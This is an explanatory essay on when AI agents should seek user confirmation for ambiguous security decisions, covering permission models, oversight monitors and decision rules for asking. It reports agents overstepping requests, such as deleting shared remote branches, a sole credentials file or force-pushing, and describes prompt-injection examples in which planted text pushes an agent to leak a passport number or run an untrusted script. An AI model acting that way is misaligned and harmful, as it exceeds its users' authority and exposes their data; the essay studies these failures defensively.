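# Human confirmation and personalisation in AI agents' ambiguous security decisions

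## What does it mean for an AI agent to ask before it acts?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as email, a browser, a payment service or a shell (a text window for running commands). A user can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent that acts on a bad idea has already sent the email or spent the money. Many agents therefore show a confirmation prompt at certain steps and wait for the user to approve or reject the proposed action. Research on agent security has not settled how often agents should ask, for which actions, or whether anything other than the user can supply the answer. These questions overlap with older research on phone permissions, browser warnings and human oversight of automated machines.

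### One task, step by step

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces agents with the example of booking a flight. Suppose the user types "book me a flight from Porto to Lisbon on Friday". The agent determines that it needs a travel reservation tool and some facts about the traveller. It takes the name and date of birth from its memory, searches for flights, submits the card details and makes the booking.

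Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, split such a run into parts and mark where a person may have to step in. A language model first turns the request into a plan and a policy. The plan is a sequence of steps, e₁ to e_T, that would complete the task. Each step e is a triple (a, I, O) of an action, its input and its output. The policy is a function π, with π(e) = 1 when the agent may take step e in the current context. For the flight, the plan might be "search, choose, pay, book", and the policy might allow the agent to use only the reservation tool and the saved card. A separate component checks both for anything unreasonable and can pass them to the user, who approves or corrects the plan before any work starts.

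The agent then turns one step of the plan into a tool call, an instruction precise enough for a program to execute, such as a search for Friday flights to Lisbon for one passenger. Another component checks the call against the policy and allows or blocks it. If the call is risky or unclear, this component can pause it and ask the user, who now approves one action rather than a whole plan. Once the call is allowed, the tool runs and returns a result, such as a page of fares. The agent reads the result and makes its next call, or revises the plan if Friday's flights are full. This repeats until the traveller has a ticket.

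A person can also intervene before the cycle begins. They can limit what the agent can reach, as when the traveller connects the reservation tool but not the bank account. They can also write a standing rule that allows or denies every action of a given kind, or sends it to the user to decide. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives an example that fits the flight, a rule that blocks passport details from going to any website except a recognised airline's. The paper adds that this rule would be wrong for a traveller who books through a specialist agency, or for one who never wants the details shared.

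The user knows different things at each of these moments. Someone approving a plan sees its outline but not the fare, and perhaps not the airline. At the payment step, the user can see the price and the payee, but a task with forty calls may bring forty such prompts. Someone who sets a boundary or writes a rule decides once and without interruption, but before seeing the cases it will apply to.

### How an action goes wrong

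Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

- Overreach: the agent understands the goal but goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised. Told to "clean up old branches", one agent at Anthropic picked out branches on the remote server and issued a delete, when the user may have meant only the local copies.
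- Honest mistake: the agent misjudges how far the effects of an action extend, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy.
- Indirect prompt injection: instructions planted in content the agent reads, such as a web page or email, try to redirect it. The page of fares might contain a line telling the agent to send the traveller's passport number to an outside address.
- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own, as a booking agent would if it kept the card number for some later purpose that its user knew nothing about. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tests every model it releases for it.

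Anthropic's remedy is to block the action, whatever the cause. The cause matters more when an agent asks first. An overreaching agent lacks permission, which the user can grant or refuse on the spot. The user will also miss an honest mistake unless the confirmation prompt shows which resource the agent is about to change. In an injection, an attacker has influenced the request the user is reviewing.

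Overreach can happen without an attacker, so researchers can measure it on harmless tasks. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as overreach if it lies outside what the request explicitly or implicitly authorised, and either changes something or reads from a listed set of sensitive places. In one scenario, the user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth looks like a leftover but holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four coding agents tested deleted the fifth file.

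Qu and colleagues found that across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overreached in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent of runs, depending on the product and the model inside it. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overreached in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent. The choice of model does not explain the difference, since Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 per cent across products. But the products differ in more than whether they ask, so the gap does not isolate the effect of asking.

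Stating the limits in the request also had a large effect. On matched scenarios, Claude Code overreached in 17.1 per cent of runs when the request did not state what the user consented to, and in none when it did. Qu and colleagues distrust the zero because an agent can match its actions against a written declaration without working out what the user would want, and real users rarely write one. A later benchmark of the same behaviour, *SNARE* (2026), found overreach in 19.51 per cent of harmless tasks overall. Both benchmarks select scenarios that are likely to expose overreach, so their figures do not measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

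### Least privilege, and the example of phones

Restricting what the agent can do limits the damage from all four causes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes the principle of least privilege as requiring access to resources with only the privileges necessary for the job. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides this into levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what goes into the call (the recipient, the amount, the file path), how much of the returned data reaches the model, and how much authority a helper agent inherits. Under these limits, the flight agent would have no email tool and could pay only the fare, only to the airline, and only at the payment step.

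Wu and colleagues explain that designers often give an agent unrestrained access to tools and data, including many that the request does not call for, because the agent can use a tool only if it knows the tool exists. Agents also often pick a more powerful tool where a weaker one would do, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. Limiting privileges to the task requires knowing what the task includes, and a request such as "book me a flight" leaves unclear whether the agent may use the passport number. Some newer systems derive the permissions from the wording of the request, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that the wording can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request can yield broader permissions than the user intended.

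Phones ran into a similar problem earlier. Up to version 5.1, Android had users grant an app its sensitive permissions when they installed or updated it. From version 6.0 on, users grant them while the app is running, for instance on opening a feature that needs one. (Install-time permissions still exist, but Android now grants them automatically at installation.)

Wu and colleagues argue that neither install-time nor runtime permission suits agents. Install-time permission requires knowing in advance what a program will need, but an agent discovers this as it works, partly from its tools' outputs. Runtime permission works on phones because an app uses only a few resources and the user is already interacting with it. An agent may need several pieces of personal data for a single request, and a user who must approve each one loses much of the benefit of delegating the task. Frequent prompts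 can also cause approval fatigue, where users start approving requests without checking them. Wu and colleagues would still use install-time permission to connect an agent to an outside account through OAuth, which lets one online service act on a user's behalf in another.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) presents a more hopeful view of the phone model. It proposes that each skill, an add-on that extends what an agent can do, declare the permissions it needs. The user would approve them, and the software running the agent would enforce them at every tool call. The paper acknowledges that the model would also bring approval fatigue and over-generous grants, both of which a malicious skill could exploit.

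### What agents on the market do

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, May 2026) surveys 59 academic papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins for every mechanism by which a person takes part in a security decision, even if only by stating the task. It sorts the mechanisms into five categories.

| Category | What the user contributes | Papers | Production systems (of 21) | Plugins |
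|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | Limits on the tools, files and networks within reach | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Runtime approval | A yes or no to a proposed operation | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Policy specification | Rules that prescribe or forbid behaviour | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| Trust labelling | Marks on data or tools as trusted or untrusted | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | Only the request itself, against which the system checks later actions | 5 | 0 | 0 |

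Wang and colleagues claim that no category offers strong protection for little user effort. Runtime approval protects well, but a single request to Claude Code to restructure a login module can set off dozens of prompts. A boundary takes less attention, but it tends only to widen, because each click on "always allow" expands it and few products let the user shrink it again. Rules in a formal language bind the agent firmly but are too difficult for most users. Rules in plain English are easy to write, but in several products nothing enforces them except the agent's own compliance. Trust labels require users to think about where data came from, which does not come naturally to them. Intent anchoring requires no effort from the user, but an injected instruction that misleads the agent may also mislead the model that checks it, and requests can fail for no visible reason.

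The trade-off between effort and protection is plausible, but it rests on the judgement of Wang and colleagues, who placed the categories on a qualitative chart and ran no user studies. Their appendix also places four research systems at low effort and high protection. One of these, RTBAS, prompts only for operations it rates as risky. No product in the survey had adopted any of the four, so the trade-off describes the products of early 2026 better than it describes what is possible.

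Vendors choose features for many reasons, so the zeros in the table don't necessarily show that 21 teams independently found people more reliable than models at judging what a user wants. The survey suggests that a safeguard nobody sees is hard to sell and confusing when it misfires, though it notes that nobody has tested either explanation.

The counts also date from April 2026 and are now out of date. Claude Code used to request approval for every file write and shell command by default, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes. That post announced an alternative, auto mode, in which a separate model reviews the agent's proposed actions and allows or blocks them in the user's place. Auto mode was first released before the survey's cut-off, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) covered the release on 25 March. Since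 the reviewer checks actions against what the user has authorised, it looks much like intent anchoring, even if the survey did not count it as such. On 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the change, and Hall (2026) confirmed it that day in *PSA*. An update of 22 October extends the default to most Claude apps.

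Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026 and mostly found either constant prompts or automatic decisions that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action under a permission, and users could not give it in advance. Its agent mode, which works through a remote browser, had no permission settings. In the Claude chatbot, they chose the setting "Needs approval", but the chatbot still created an email draft without a prompt because it inferred permission from the request. They found no way to prevent this short of blocking the tool.

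They agree with Wang and colleagues that users need control, but they want enforcement that depends less on the user's answers. They also raise a case that the survey leaves out by focusing on the user's intent. A customer-service agent works for many people with conflicting aims, and it would be a mistake to let any one of them decide what the agent may do.

### Act, ask, refuse, or decide from known preferences

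In the earlier example of the flight from Porto to Lisbon, the reservation tool might require a passport number, which a domestic booking should not need. Wu and colleagues note that such a tool may be malicious, compromised or merely buggy. The agent can act by sending the number and finishing the booking, but if the tool is malicious, the disclosure cannot be undone. It can refuse, which protects the number but may mean the traveller loses the seat. It can also ask the traveller, which helps if they read the prompt and have some idea whether the request is normal.

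The agent can instead decide from what it knows of the traveller's preferences. Wu and colleagues favour this approach and propose an assistant that learns from the earlier permission decisions of the user and of similar users, then answers in the user's place. That spares the traveller an interruption. The risk is that permission to give an airline a passport number last month is poor evidence that the traveller would let a reservation site have it today. The same point follows more generally from contextual integrity, the theory that sharing information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its context. Two of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed update their policies from the user's past choices in this way and give the user no means to prevent or reverse the update.

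## Which security decisions depend on what the user wants?

An agent asked to "book me a flight from Porto to Lisbon" cannot tell from the request whether the traveller would share their passport number with a reservation site. Only the traveller knows, and perhaps not until asked. A security decision like this is ambiguous because the right answer depends on the user's meaning, preferences or context and cannot be determined from the request alone. Many other security decisions are not ambiguous. For example, an agent should never send the passport number to an address planted in a web page, whoever the traveller is.

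### Two kinds of ambiguity

Xiang and colleagues argue that some security decisions will remain ambiguous however good the models become. Their position paper on defences against indirect prompt injection supports this claim with examples rather than experiments, and describes two kinds of ambiguity.

Some security decisions depend on what the user means by ambiguous wording. If a user asks an agent to fetch and summarise all urgent emails, "urgent" could mean emails that mention a deadline within 24 hours or emails with a certain label, and even a model with a perfect command of English would not know which. This request has little to do with security, since a summary of the wrong emails exposes nothing to anyone else. But if the user wants the urgent emails forwarded to a colleague, interpreting "urgent" becomes a security decision because it determines what the colleague sees.

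The other kind is ambiguous objective alignment, where an action looks relevant to the task but the user or their employer might still find it unacceptable. For example, a developer asks a coding agent to look into a bug report on GitHub and propose a fix. One of the report's steps for reproducing the bug downloads a script from the internet and runs it immediately. Running the script would serve the task, but an attacker could have written the report, and the script could steal passwords or alter the code. The developer wants the agent to do whatever it takes to reproduce the bug, but may also want it never to run untrusted code without approval. The same conflict arises when the agent reads a recommendation to install a package (a bundle of ready-made code) that looks useful but has been compromised by an attacker.

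The two examples share a label, but Xiang and colleagues' claim about perfect models fits the emails much better than the package. The user decides what "urgent" means, and no fact about the world could prove them wrong. Whether a package is malicious, however, is a fact about the package, and a perfect model with time to inspect the code might well discover it. The developer can still say how much unverified code they will tolerate on this machine to fix this bug. Xiang and colleagues come close to saying this when they suggest that an organisation's policy could settle the package case instead of a person.

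Even for the emails, a model might guess well if it could see which messages the user had answered within the hour, but that information would also have come from the user, only earlier. Wang and colleagues answer the objection that better models will soon make human involvement unnecessary by arguing that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes with the context it has but cannot supply context that nobody gave it. They cite experiments on vaguely specified programming tasks, in which agents that could ask questions succeeded up to 74 per cent more often than agents that could not. Those experiments measured success at the task, so they support the point about missing context but do not show that asking questions makes agents safer.

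### Ambiguity and risk as reasons to ask

Xiang and colleagues propose an architecture in which two components can consult the user. The component that reviews the plan and the policy can ask the user to state a preference or clarify the goal. The component that checks each action can ask the user when the action is high-risk or ambiguous. They also describe a way to handle instructions from outside sources, such as the download step in the bug report. The model first lists every instruction it intends to follow, and the system traces each one to its source. The system can then block all outside instructions or ask the user to confirm each one. If confirming each one would require too many prompts, a separate model can judge the proposed change from a structured summary, without seeing the outside text.

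Xiang and colleagues consider ambiguity a more fundamental reason for confirmation prompts than the risk of the action, which is the reason designers usually give. Suppose a user tells an agent to transfer €5,000 to a named account. The action is risky but clear, and the only reason to confirm it is that the agent may have made a mistake or an attacker may have changed the number. Better models and defences weaken that reason, but they don't reveal what a user means by a word such as "urgent". Xiang and colleagues accept that, for now, people may have to approve some steps that are fairly clear but have high stakes, such as a change to the security policy.

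Ambiguity is more fundamental but not necessarily more pressing, since a vague word with trivial consequences may not be worth interrupting the user to clarify. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) proposes that an agent's caution depend mainly on whether the action can be undone. The two proposals are compatible because ambiguity determines whether the user has anything to add, while reversibility determines how much harm a wrong guess would do.

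Bhatia and Neuman also distinguish whether an action follows the rules, such as staying within a budget, from whether it is what the user wanted. Developers often confuse these two questions. A program can check rule-following beforehand and confirm it afterwards, but it can only estimate what the user wanted. Nobody can confirm that estimate afterwards, because nobody can observe what the user had in mind, and later feedback partly reflects how things turned out. Bhatia and Neuman want systems to report a pass or fail on the rules alongside an openly uncertain estimate of how well the action matches the user's intent. Wang and colleagues call people the only available "ground-truth oracle" for their own goals. By Bhatia and Neuman's argument, this is slightly too strong, since a click on "approve" is also only evidence of what someone wants, though usually better evidence than a model's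 guess.

Their main example shows that blocking an action can also go against the user's wishes. An agent pays a holding deposit on a flat, and the letting agency's own agent then demands the applicant's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor blocks the data transfer, as its rules require, and the applicant loses both the flat and the deposit. Some applicants would rather lose the deposit than hand over their bank history and others would not, but the monitor blocks the transfer without notifying the applicant that there is a choice.

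### The same disclosure, right for one user and wrong for another

Contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy introduced above with the passport number, helps identify what the agent is missing in such cases. The theory describes any flow of information by five parameters, and according to *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022), a change in any one of them can change what people expect. The parameters are easiest to see in an example adapted from *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026). An employee asks an agent to write to their manager requesting Friday off. The employee's calendar shows a second-round interview at another company that day.

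- Sender: the employee, through the agent.
- Recipient: the manager.
- Subject, the person the information is about: the employee.
- Information type: the reason for the absence, a job interview.
- Transmission principle, the terms on which the information may pass: unknown to the agent.

Suppose two employees, Ana and Ben, make this request in the same words. Ana is keeping her job search secret. Ben's contract is about to end, and his manager, who is his referee, has asked to hear about every interview. A message that mentions the interview would reveal Ana's secret but be right for Ben. The first four parameters are identical, and only the terms differ. If neither employee has explained the situation to the agent, it can't tell the two cases apart.

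General norms still help here. Most people would not want their employer to learn of a job search, so the agent could leave out the reason by default, and Ben would lose little. Such a default works well when one mistake is much worse than the other, but less well when both are serious and people's preferences differ. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often disagreed about what counts as a privacy violation.

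They draw a different lesson from that disagreement. They argue that because users also tend to overshare, an agent cannot rely on them to specify what to withhold and has to protect them without being asked. They compared several ways of doing so in 792 scenarios, with language models playing the recipients and judging the results. Replacing the true reason with a plausible false one scored highest on a combined measure of privacy and usefulness, at 0.764, against 0.730 for leaving the reason out. But if the agent tells Ana's manager that she has a dental appointment, it has lied to her employer in her name. Ana should decide whether it may do that, just as she should decide whether it mentions the interview.

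Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, extend the five parameters from disclosures to all actions. The sender becomes whoever originated the request, the information type includes the tool call itself, and the transmission principle becomes the authority the user has delegated to the agent. For example, the contracts department might send an email asking the user's assistant to confirm receipt. The assistant is authorised to reply if the user told it to reply and confirm receipt, but not if the user asked only for a summary of pending emails. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, got this wrong about half the time, sending replies for users who had asked only for a summary.

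### An impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use the parameters to argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack without also blocking some legitimate actions. They give the example of an email in which the sender requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on the request if the approval is real but not if a fraudster made it up, and the text of the email is the same in both cases.

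An attacker can supply a false value for any of the parameters, chosen so that the action would be appropriate if the value were true. Even when the agent has all five right, the attacker can make the action seem to serve the user's interests, for example by claiming that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. A policy that rejects all such claims will also reject the true ones.

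An appendix gives a formal version. Let a be an action, w⁺ a state of the world in which a is appropriate, and w⁻ a state in which a is inappropriate and which an attacker could bring about. Let O(w) be everything the agent has observed in state w when it decides: what it has verified and what it has not, including its memory and the results of its tools. Suppose that O(w⁺) = O(w⁻) = o. The agent's policy can depend only on o, so the agent performs a with the same probability p in both states. It wrongly acts in w⁻ with probability p and wrongly blocks in w⁺ with probability 1 − p. Since

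p + (1 − p) = 1,

at least one of the two errors has a probability of one half or more. If the policy does not randomise, p is 0 or 1, and the agent is certain to be wrong in one of the states.

The arithmetic is trivial, so the force of the argument lies in its assumptions.

- A pair of states like this has to exist. The theorem does not show that one exists in any particular deployment, since this depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker controls.
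- The attacker's story must be consistent with everything the agent has verified.
- Someone must already have settled which norm applies, and therefore which action is appropriate in each state.
- The agent must decide on the observations it has. If a further check correctly reveals whether the action is appropriate, the two states no longer look alike and the theorem does not apply to them.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect indistinguishable pairs to become more common as agents gain autonomy. The "always" in their title rests more on this forecast than on the proof. The theorem does not establish how often an agent would meet such a pair. An agent that met one in every ten thousand emails could get every one wrong and still be very useful.

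The theorem is about attacks, but its arithmetic also applies when there is no attacker. Ana's agent and Ben's agent observe the same things but should act in opposite ways, so any policy they share will fail one of the two with a probability of at least one half. Xiang and colleagues describe the same limit with the urgent emails.

### Missing preferences and missing facts

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian list several ways to tell two such states apart: cryptographic proof of who sent a message, a check against outside records, or a question to the user. Asking the user is enough for Ana and Ben, because each of them is the authority on what their manager may know. For the refund, asking helps only if the user knows whether the head of department approved it. If the user has seen only the same email as the agent, the theorem applies to their answer too, because it covers any human or machine that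 must decide from those observations.

Xiang and colleagues admit that human developers also run malicious code when following troubleshooting guides, which limits the case for asking them. A developer's approval of an unfamiliar package may add no information about whether it is safe. It would be better to inspect the package or apply a policy that someone had time to think through. Anthropic's default settings for auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions, are one such policy. They let the agent install packages that the project already lists as its own, and treat running code copied from outside repositories as something to block. An attacker could still compromise a listed package, but a developer asked to approve it would probably not notice that either.

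Sometimes neither the user nor the agent knows the missing fact. Xiang and colleagues imagine the request "Pay Joe back for the bouquet of flowers he bought at Store XYZ". The agent searches the web for the price, and a planted instruction makes it pay too much. The user may not know what the bouquet cost, but Joe does, and a receipt would show the price.

Most of the requests discussed so far contain both sorts of doubt.

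| Request | What only the user can settle | What someone has to check elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the urgent emails to a colleague | What counts as urgent | Whether the address is really the colleague's |
| Investigate the bug report | How much risk from unknown code the fix is worth | Whether the script is malicious |
| Pay Joe back for the flowers | Which Joe, if the user knows two | What the flowers cost |

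Agents may more often lack facts about the world than information about what the user wants. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) analysed 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, and found that 89.1 per cent concerned information about the world and 10.9 per cent concerned information that had to come from the user. Customer service relies largely on company rules and booking records, so a personal assistant would probably need more information from its user. The count also covers all missing information, not only what matters for security. Even so, an agent that asked the user whenever it was unsure would often be asking the wrong source.

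An agent can try to distinguish uncertainty about the request from uncertainty about its own action. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model rate its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1, separately from its confidence in its chosen action. A rating of 0.5 means that the request leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has an unstated preference. A high rating is a reason to ask the user, whereas low confidence in the action alone may just mean that the agent should look at the page again.

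Current agents are weaker at decisions that depend on what the user wants. *iPrefBench* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone for a particular person. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6 per cent of the required actions but made only 69.4 per cent of the user-dependent decisions correctly, and it succeeded on 47.7 per cent of tasks overall. When the user's previously preferred option was no longer available, the agents asked 2.3 times as many questions, and every agent did better on information that only the user could provide.

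### When the request leaves the agent's authority vague

Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a legitimate action differs from an attack in its authorisation, above all in who issued the command. One of them constructed a plausible legitimate scenario for each of the 45 attack tasks in two security benchmarks, AgentDojo and WASP. In AgentDojo, for example, an attacker tries to make an agent send someone's passport and bank details to an outside address, but a person who had hired an agency to prepare a visa application might request the same thing. On this view, the agent's problem is mostly that it doesn't know the source of the command, which a system can record without asking anyone about their preferences.

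This is persuasive for prompt injection, where the command comes from someone with no right to give it. It does not settle two cases from Anthropic's incident log, in which the user did give the command but it is unclear what the command covered. Siu and colleagues have a separate test for this, whether each action serves the authorised task, but they acknowledge that applying it requires some model of what the user intended.

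One is the earlier example of overreach, the request to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent tried to delete branches on a server shared with colleagues. Anthropic's reasons for blocking this are that it was unclear which copies the user meant, the request was vague, and the deletion was irreversible. "Old" is ambiguous, like "urgent", and the user could clarify it in a sentence. Whether a colleague still needs one of the branches is a question of fact that the user may not be able to answer.

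In the other incident, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a computation on a shared cluster of machines. The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic objects that this may not have been the job the user meant, and that it could have belonged to someone else. Only the user can say which job they meant, but the cluster's records should show who owns each one. If the job is a colleague's, the user has no authority to approve its deletion. The agent should therefore first look up which jobs belong to the user. If there is only one, it may not need to ask. If there are several, it can list them and let the user choose.

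In such cases, auto mode's reviewer treats what the user's request establishes as authorised, and anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. The rule is strict but hard to apply. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user's words covered it. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the reviewer took this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites a branch's existing history and which the user had never mentioned.

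An agent can only ask about an ambiguity that it notices. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes several cases built around ambiguous or contradictory instructions, including one in which "clear" could mean archive, delete, publish or resolve some notifications. None of the models tested pointed out the ambiguity in any of these cases. Where a model did no harm, it had happened to pick the less risky reading, which the paper calls "safety-by-luck". Asking more often would not fix this by itself, since Claude Opus 4.7 went too far in one case and asked for needless clarification in another.

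Users can remove some of the doubt by stating limits in advance. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email makes two requests. One falls within the authority that the user has delegated, and the other asks for a message to an outside contact that the user has not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65 per cent of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the user had also stated that messages to outsiders needed their approval, the rate fell to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. But the user has to think of the limit beforehand, and someone who asks an agent to clean up old branches may not have thought about the shared server.

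## When is it worth interrupting the user?

An agent that notices an ambiguity still has to decide whether to ask about it. Before deleting old branches, it could ask whether to delete them from the shared server as well as locally, and the answer might save a colleague's work. It could also ask how to sort its list of deleted branches, but the answer would matter little. Both questions interrupt the user. Decision theory compares asking with not asking by the expected value of each, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are.

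### A rule for asking

A simple version of the comparison needs six quantities:

- p, the chance that the user does not want the proposed action
- L, the loss if an unwanted action goes ahead
- B, the benefit of a wanted action
- d, the user's catch rate, here the chance that they reject an unwanted action when asked
- r, the chance that they reject a wanted action by mistake
- c, the cost of the interruption, including the user's time and broken concentration

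Suppose all amounts are in euros and refusing to act is worth 0. If the agent acts without asking, the expected value is

(1 − p)·B − p·L.

If it asks, a wanted action goes ahead unless the user rejects it by mistake, and an unwanted one goes ahead only if the user misses it. The interruption costs c either way, so the expected value is

(1 − p)·(1 − r)·B − p·(1 − d)·L − c.

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that asking beats acting when

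p·d·L − (1 − p)·r·B − c > 0.

The first term is the loss that the user's review prevents, and the second is the benefit lost to mistaken rejections.

In this hypothetical example, an agent is about to make a payment that has a 2 per cent chance of being unwanted (p = 0.02). An unwanted payment loses €500, a prompt takes €2 worth of the user's time and attention, and the user never rejects a payment they want (r = 0). If the user catches every unwanted payment, the prompt is worth 0.02 × 1 × 500 − 2 = €8. If the user catches only 13.6 per cent of them, a figure from the research on repeated prompts covered below, the prompt is worth 0.02 × 0.136 × 500 − 2 = −€0.64. The payment is equally risky in both cases, but the prompt is worth showing only if the user catches more than one in five unwanted payments.

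Asking also has to beat refusing, and that depends on the benefit.

| Option | Expected value if B = €20 | Expected value if B = €5 |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | €9.60 | −€5.10 |
| Ask a perfect reviewer | €17.60 | €2.90 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent | €8.96 | −€5.74 |
| Refuse | €0 | €0 |

If the reviewer is inattentive, the agent should make the €20 payment and refuse the €5 one, both without asking. Asking about the €5 payment is the worst option in the column, because the user will probably approve whatever the agent proposes and will also have lost attention valued at €2.

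The catch rate also determines the range of p in which the agent should ask the user. For the €20 payment, asking a perfect reviewer is the best option when p is between 0.4 and 90 per cent. With a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, that range shrinks to between 2.9 and 4.0 per cent. The agent should act if p is below the range and refuse if p is above it.

### Each prompt can weaken the next

A user's catch rate varies with how closely they check, which the rule so far doesn't account for. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they adjusted their checks to the perceived stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Adjusting to the stakes helps when users can see them, but a user who doesn't realise that a file is the only copy has no reason to check more closely.

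The catch rate can also fall as prompts accumulate, so each prompt can increase later losses. In another invented case, an action has p = 0.01 and L = €500. Considered alone, a prompt to a perfect reviewer is worth 5 − 2 = €3. But suppose it lowers the catch rate by one percentage point for the next 50 prompts, each of which guards against an expected loss of €10. This adds 0.01 × 50 × 10 = €5 in expected later losses, so the prompt causes a net expected loss of €2. A rule that evaluates each prompt separately would still show it, and would therefore ask too often.

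*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this effect on 125 actions by coding agents, chosen mostly because they were hard to judge. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear cases, and a language model scored the rest. Every action that scored at or above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action until the number of prompts exceeded a set capacity, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further prompt, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25 prompts, for example, the reviewer reaches that minimum at the 65th prompt.

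When every action went to that reviewer, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. The best policy sent 64 per cent of actions to review and let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72 per cent of actions to review, and the share of dangerous actions that got through fell from 39 to 22 per cent. By contrast, when Turan assumed a perfect reviewer and weighted a missed catastrophe 50 times as heavily as a needless prompt, the best policy was to ask about almost everything.

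Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that the slope and the floor were not fitted to real people. The simulation shows that asking about everything can be less safe than asking about fewer things, but not how many prompts a day are too many.

### Older versions of the idea

The rule is close to one in Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software may take the next step. The paper described LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open in Microsoft Outlook and could draft a calendar appointment from it. LookOut estimated p(G|E), the probability that the user had the goal (G) of scheduling something, given the evidence in the email (E). It could then do nothing, ask the user, or go ahead.

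Horvitz assigned a utility u to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. If A is the action and ¬G means that the user does not have the goal, the expected utility of acting is

p(G|E)·u(A,G) + [1 − p(G|E)]·u(A,¬G).

The value of each option is a straight line when plotted against p(G|E), and the program should choose the option whose line is highest at the current p(G|E). Asking is usually worse than acting when the user wants the action and better when they don't, so asking can be the best option over a middle range between two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. The range of 2.9 to 4.0 per cent in the payment example is derived the same way, with p equal to 1 − p(G|E).

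Horvitz also let the utilities change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window bothers someone more when they are absorbed in other work, so the program should be surer before it opens one. But LookOut's worst mistake was usually opening an unwanted window, and the paper has no separate term for a user who says yes without thinking. When an agent can make payments or delete data, whether it should ask at all can depend on that risk.

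Machine learning has a related tradition. A classifier with a reject option can decline to label an input when its confidence is too low. Learning to defer goes further by considering whether the person who takes over is likely to do better. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, give the usual training objective. A gate g(x) is the probability that the machine handles case x, and training minimises the average of

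g(x)·[machine is wrong on x] + (1 − g(x))·[human is wrong on x],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. A case on which the machine is unsure should stay with the machine if the human would do even worse. The developer who cannot tell a compromised package from a safe one is such a human.

Most of these methods assume that the human's accuracy never changes. Zhang and colleagues instead have the gate count the cases it has already sent to the human. In their model, the expert improves during a short warm-up, then tires and levels off. They report higher accuracy than earlier methods on several image datasets when the human handles the same share of cases, but they simulated the fatigue rather than measuring it. The warm-up implies that a reviewer who sees almost no cases may also perform below their best.

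### Choosing which question to ask

An agent can often ask the user a more useful question than "Approve or reject?" Value of information is the standard way to compare questions. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the concept to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966), and applies it to language-model agents as follows.

The agent holds a belief b, a set of probabilities over what the user might want. Let V(b) be the expected value of the best action under that belief. For each candidate question q, the agent imagines the possible answers y, works out what it would believe after each one, written b_y, and finds the value of the best action it could then take. The value of the question is

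VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q, b)·V(b_y) − V(b).

The agent asks the question with the highest VoI(q) − c, and acts without asking if no question scores above zero. An answer that would not change the action has no value, however much the agent would learn from it.

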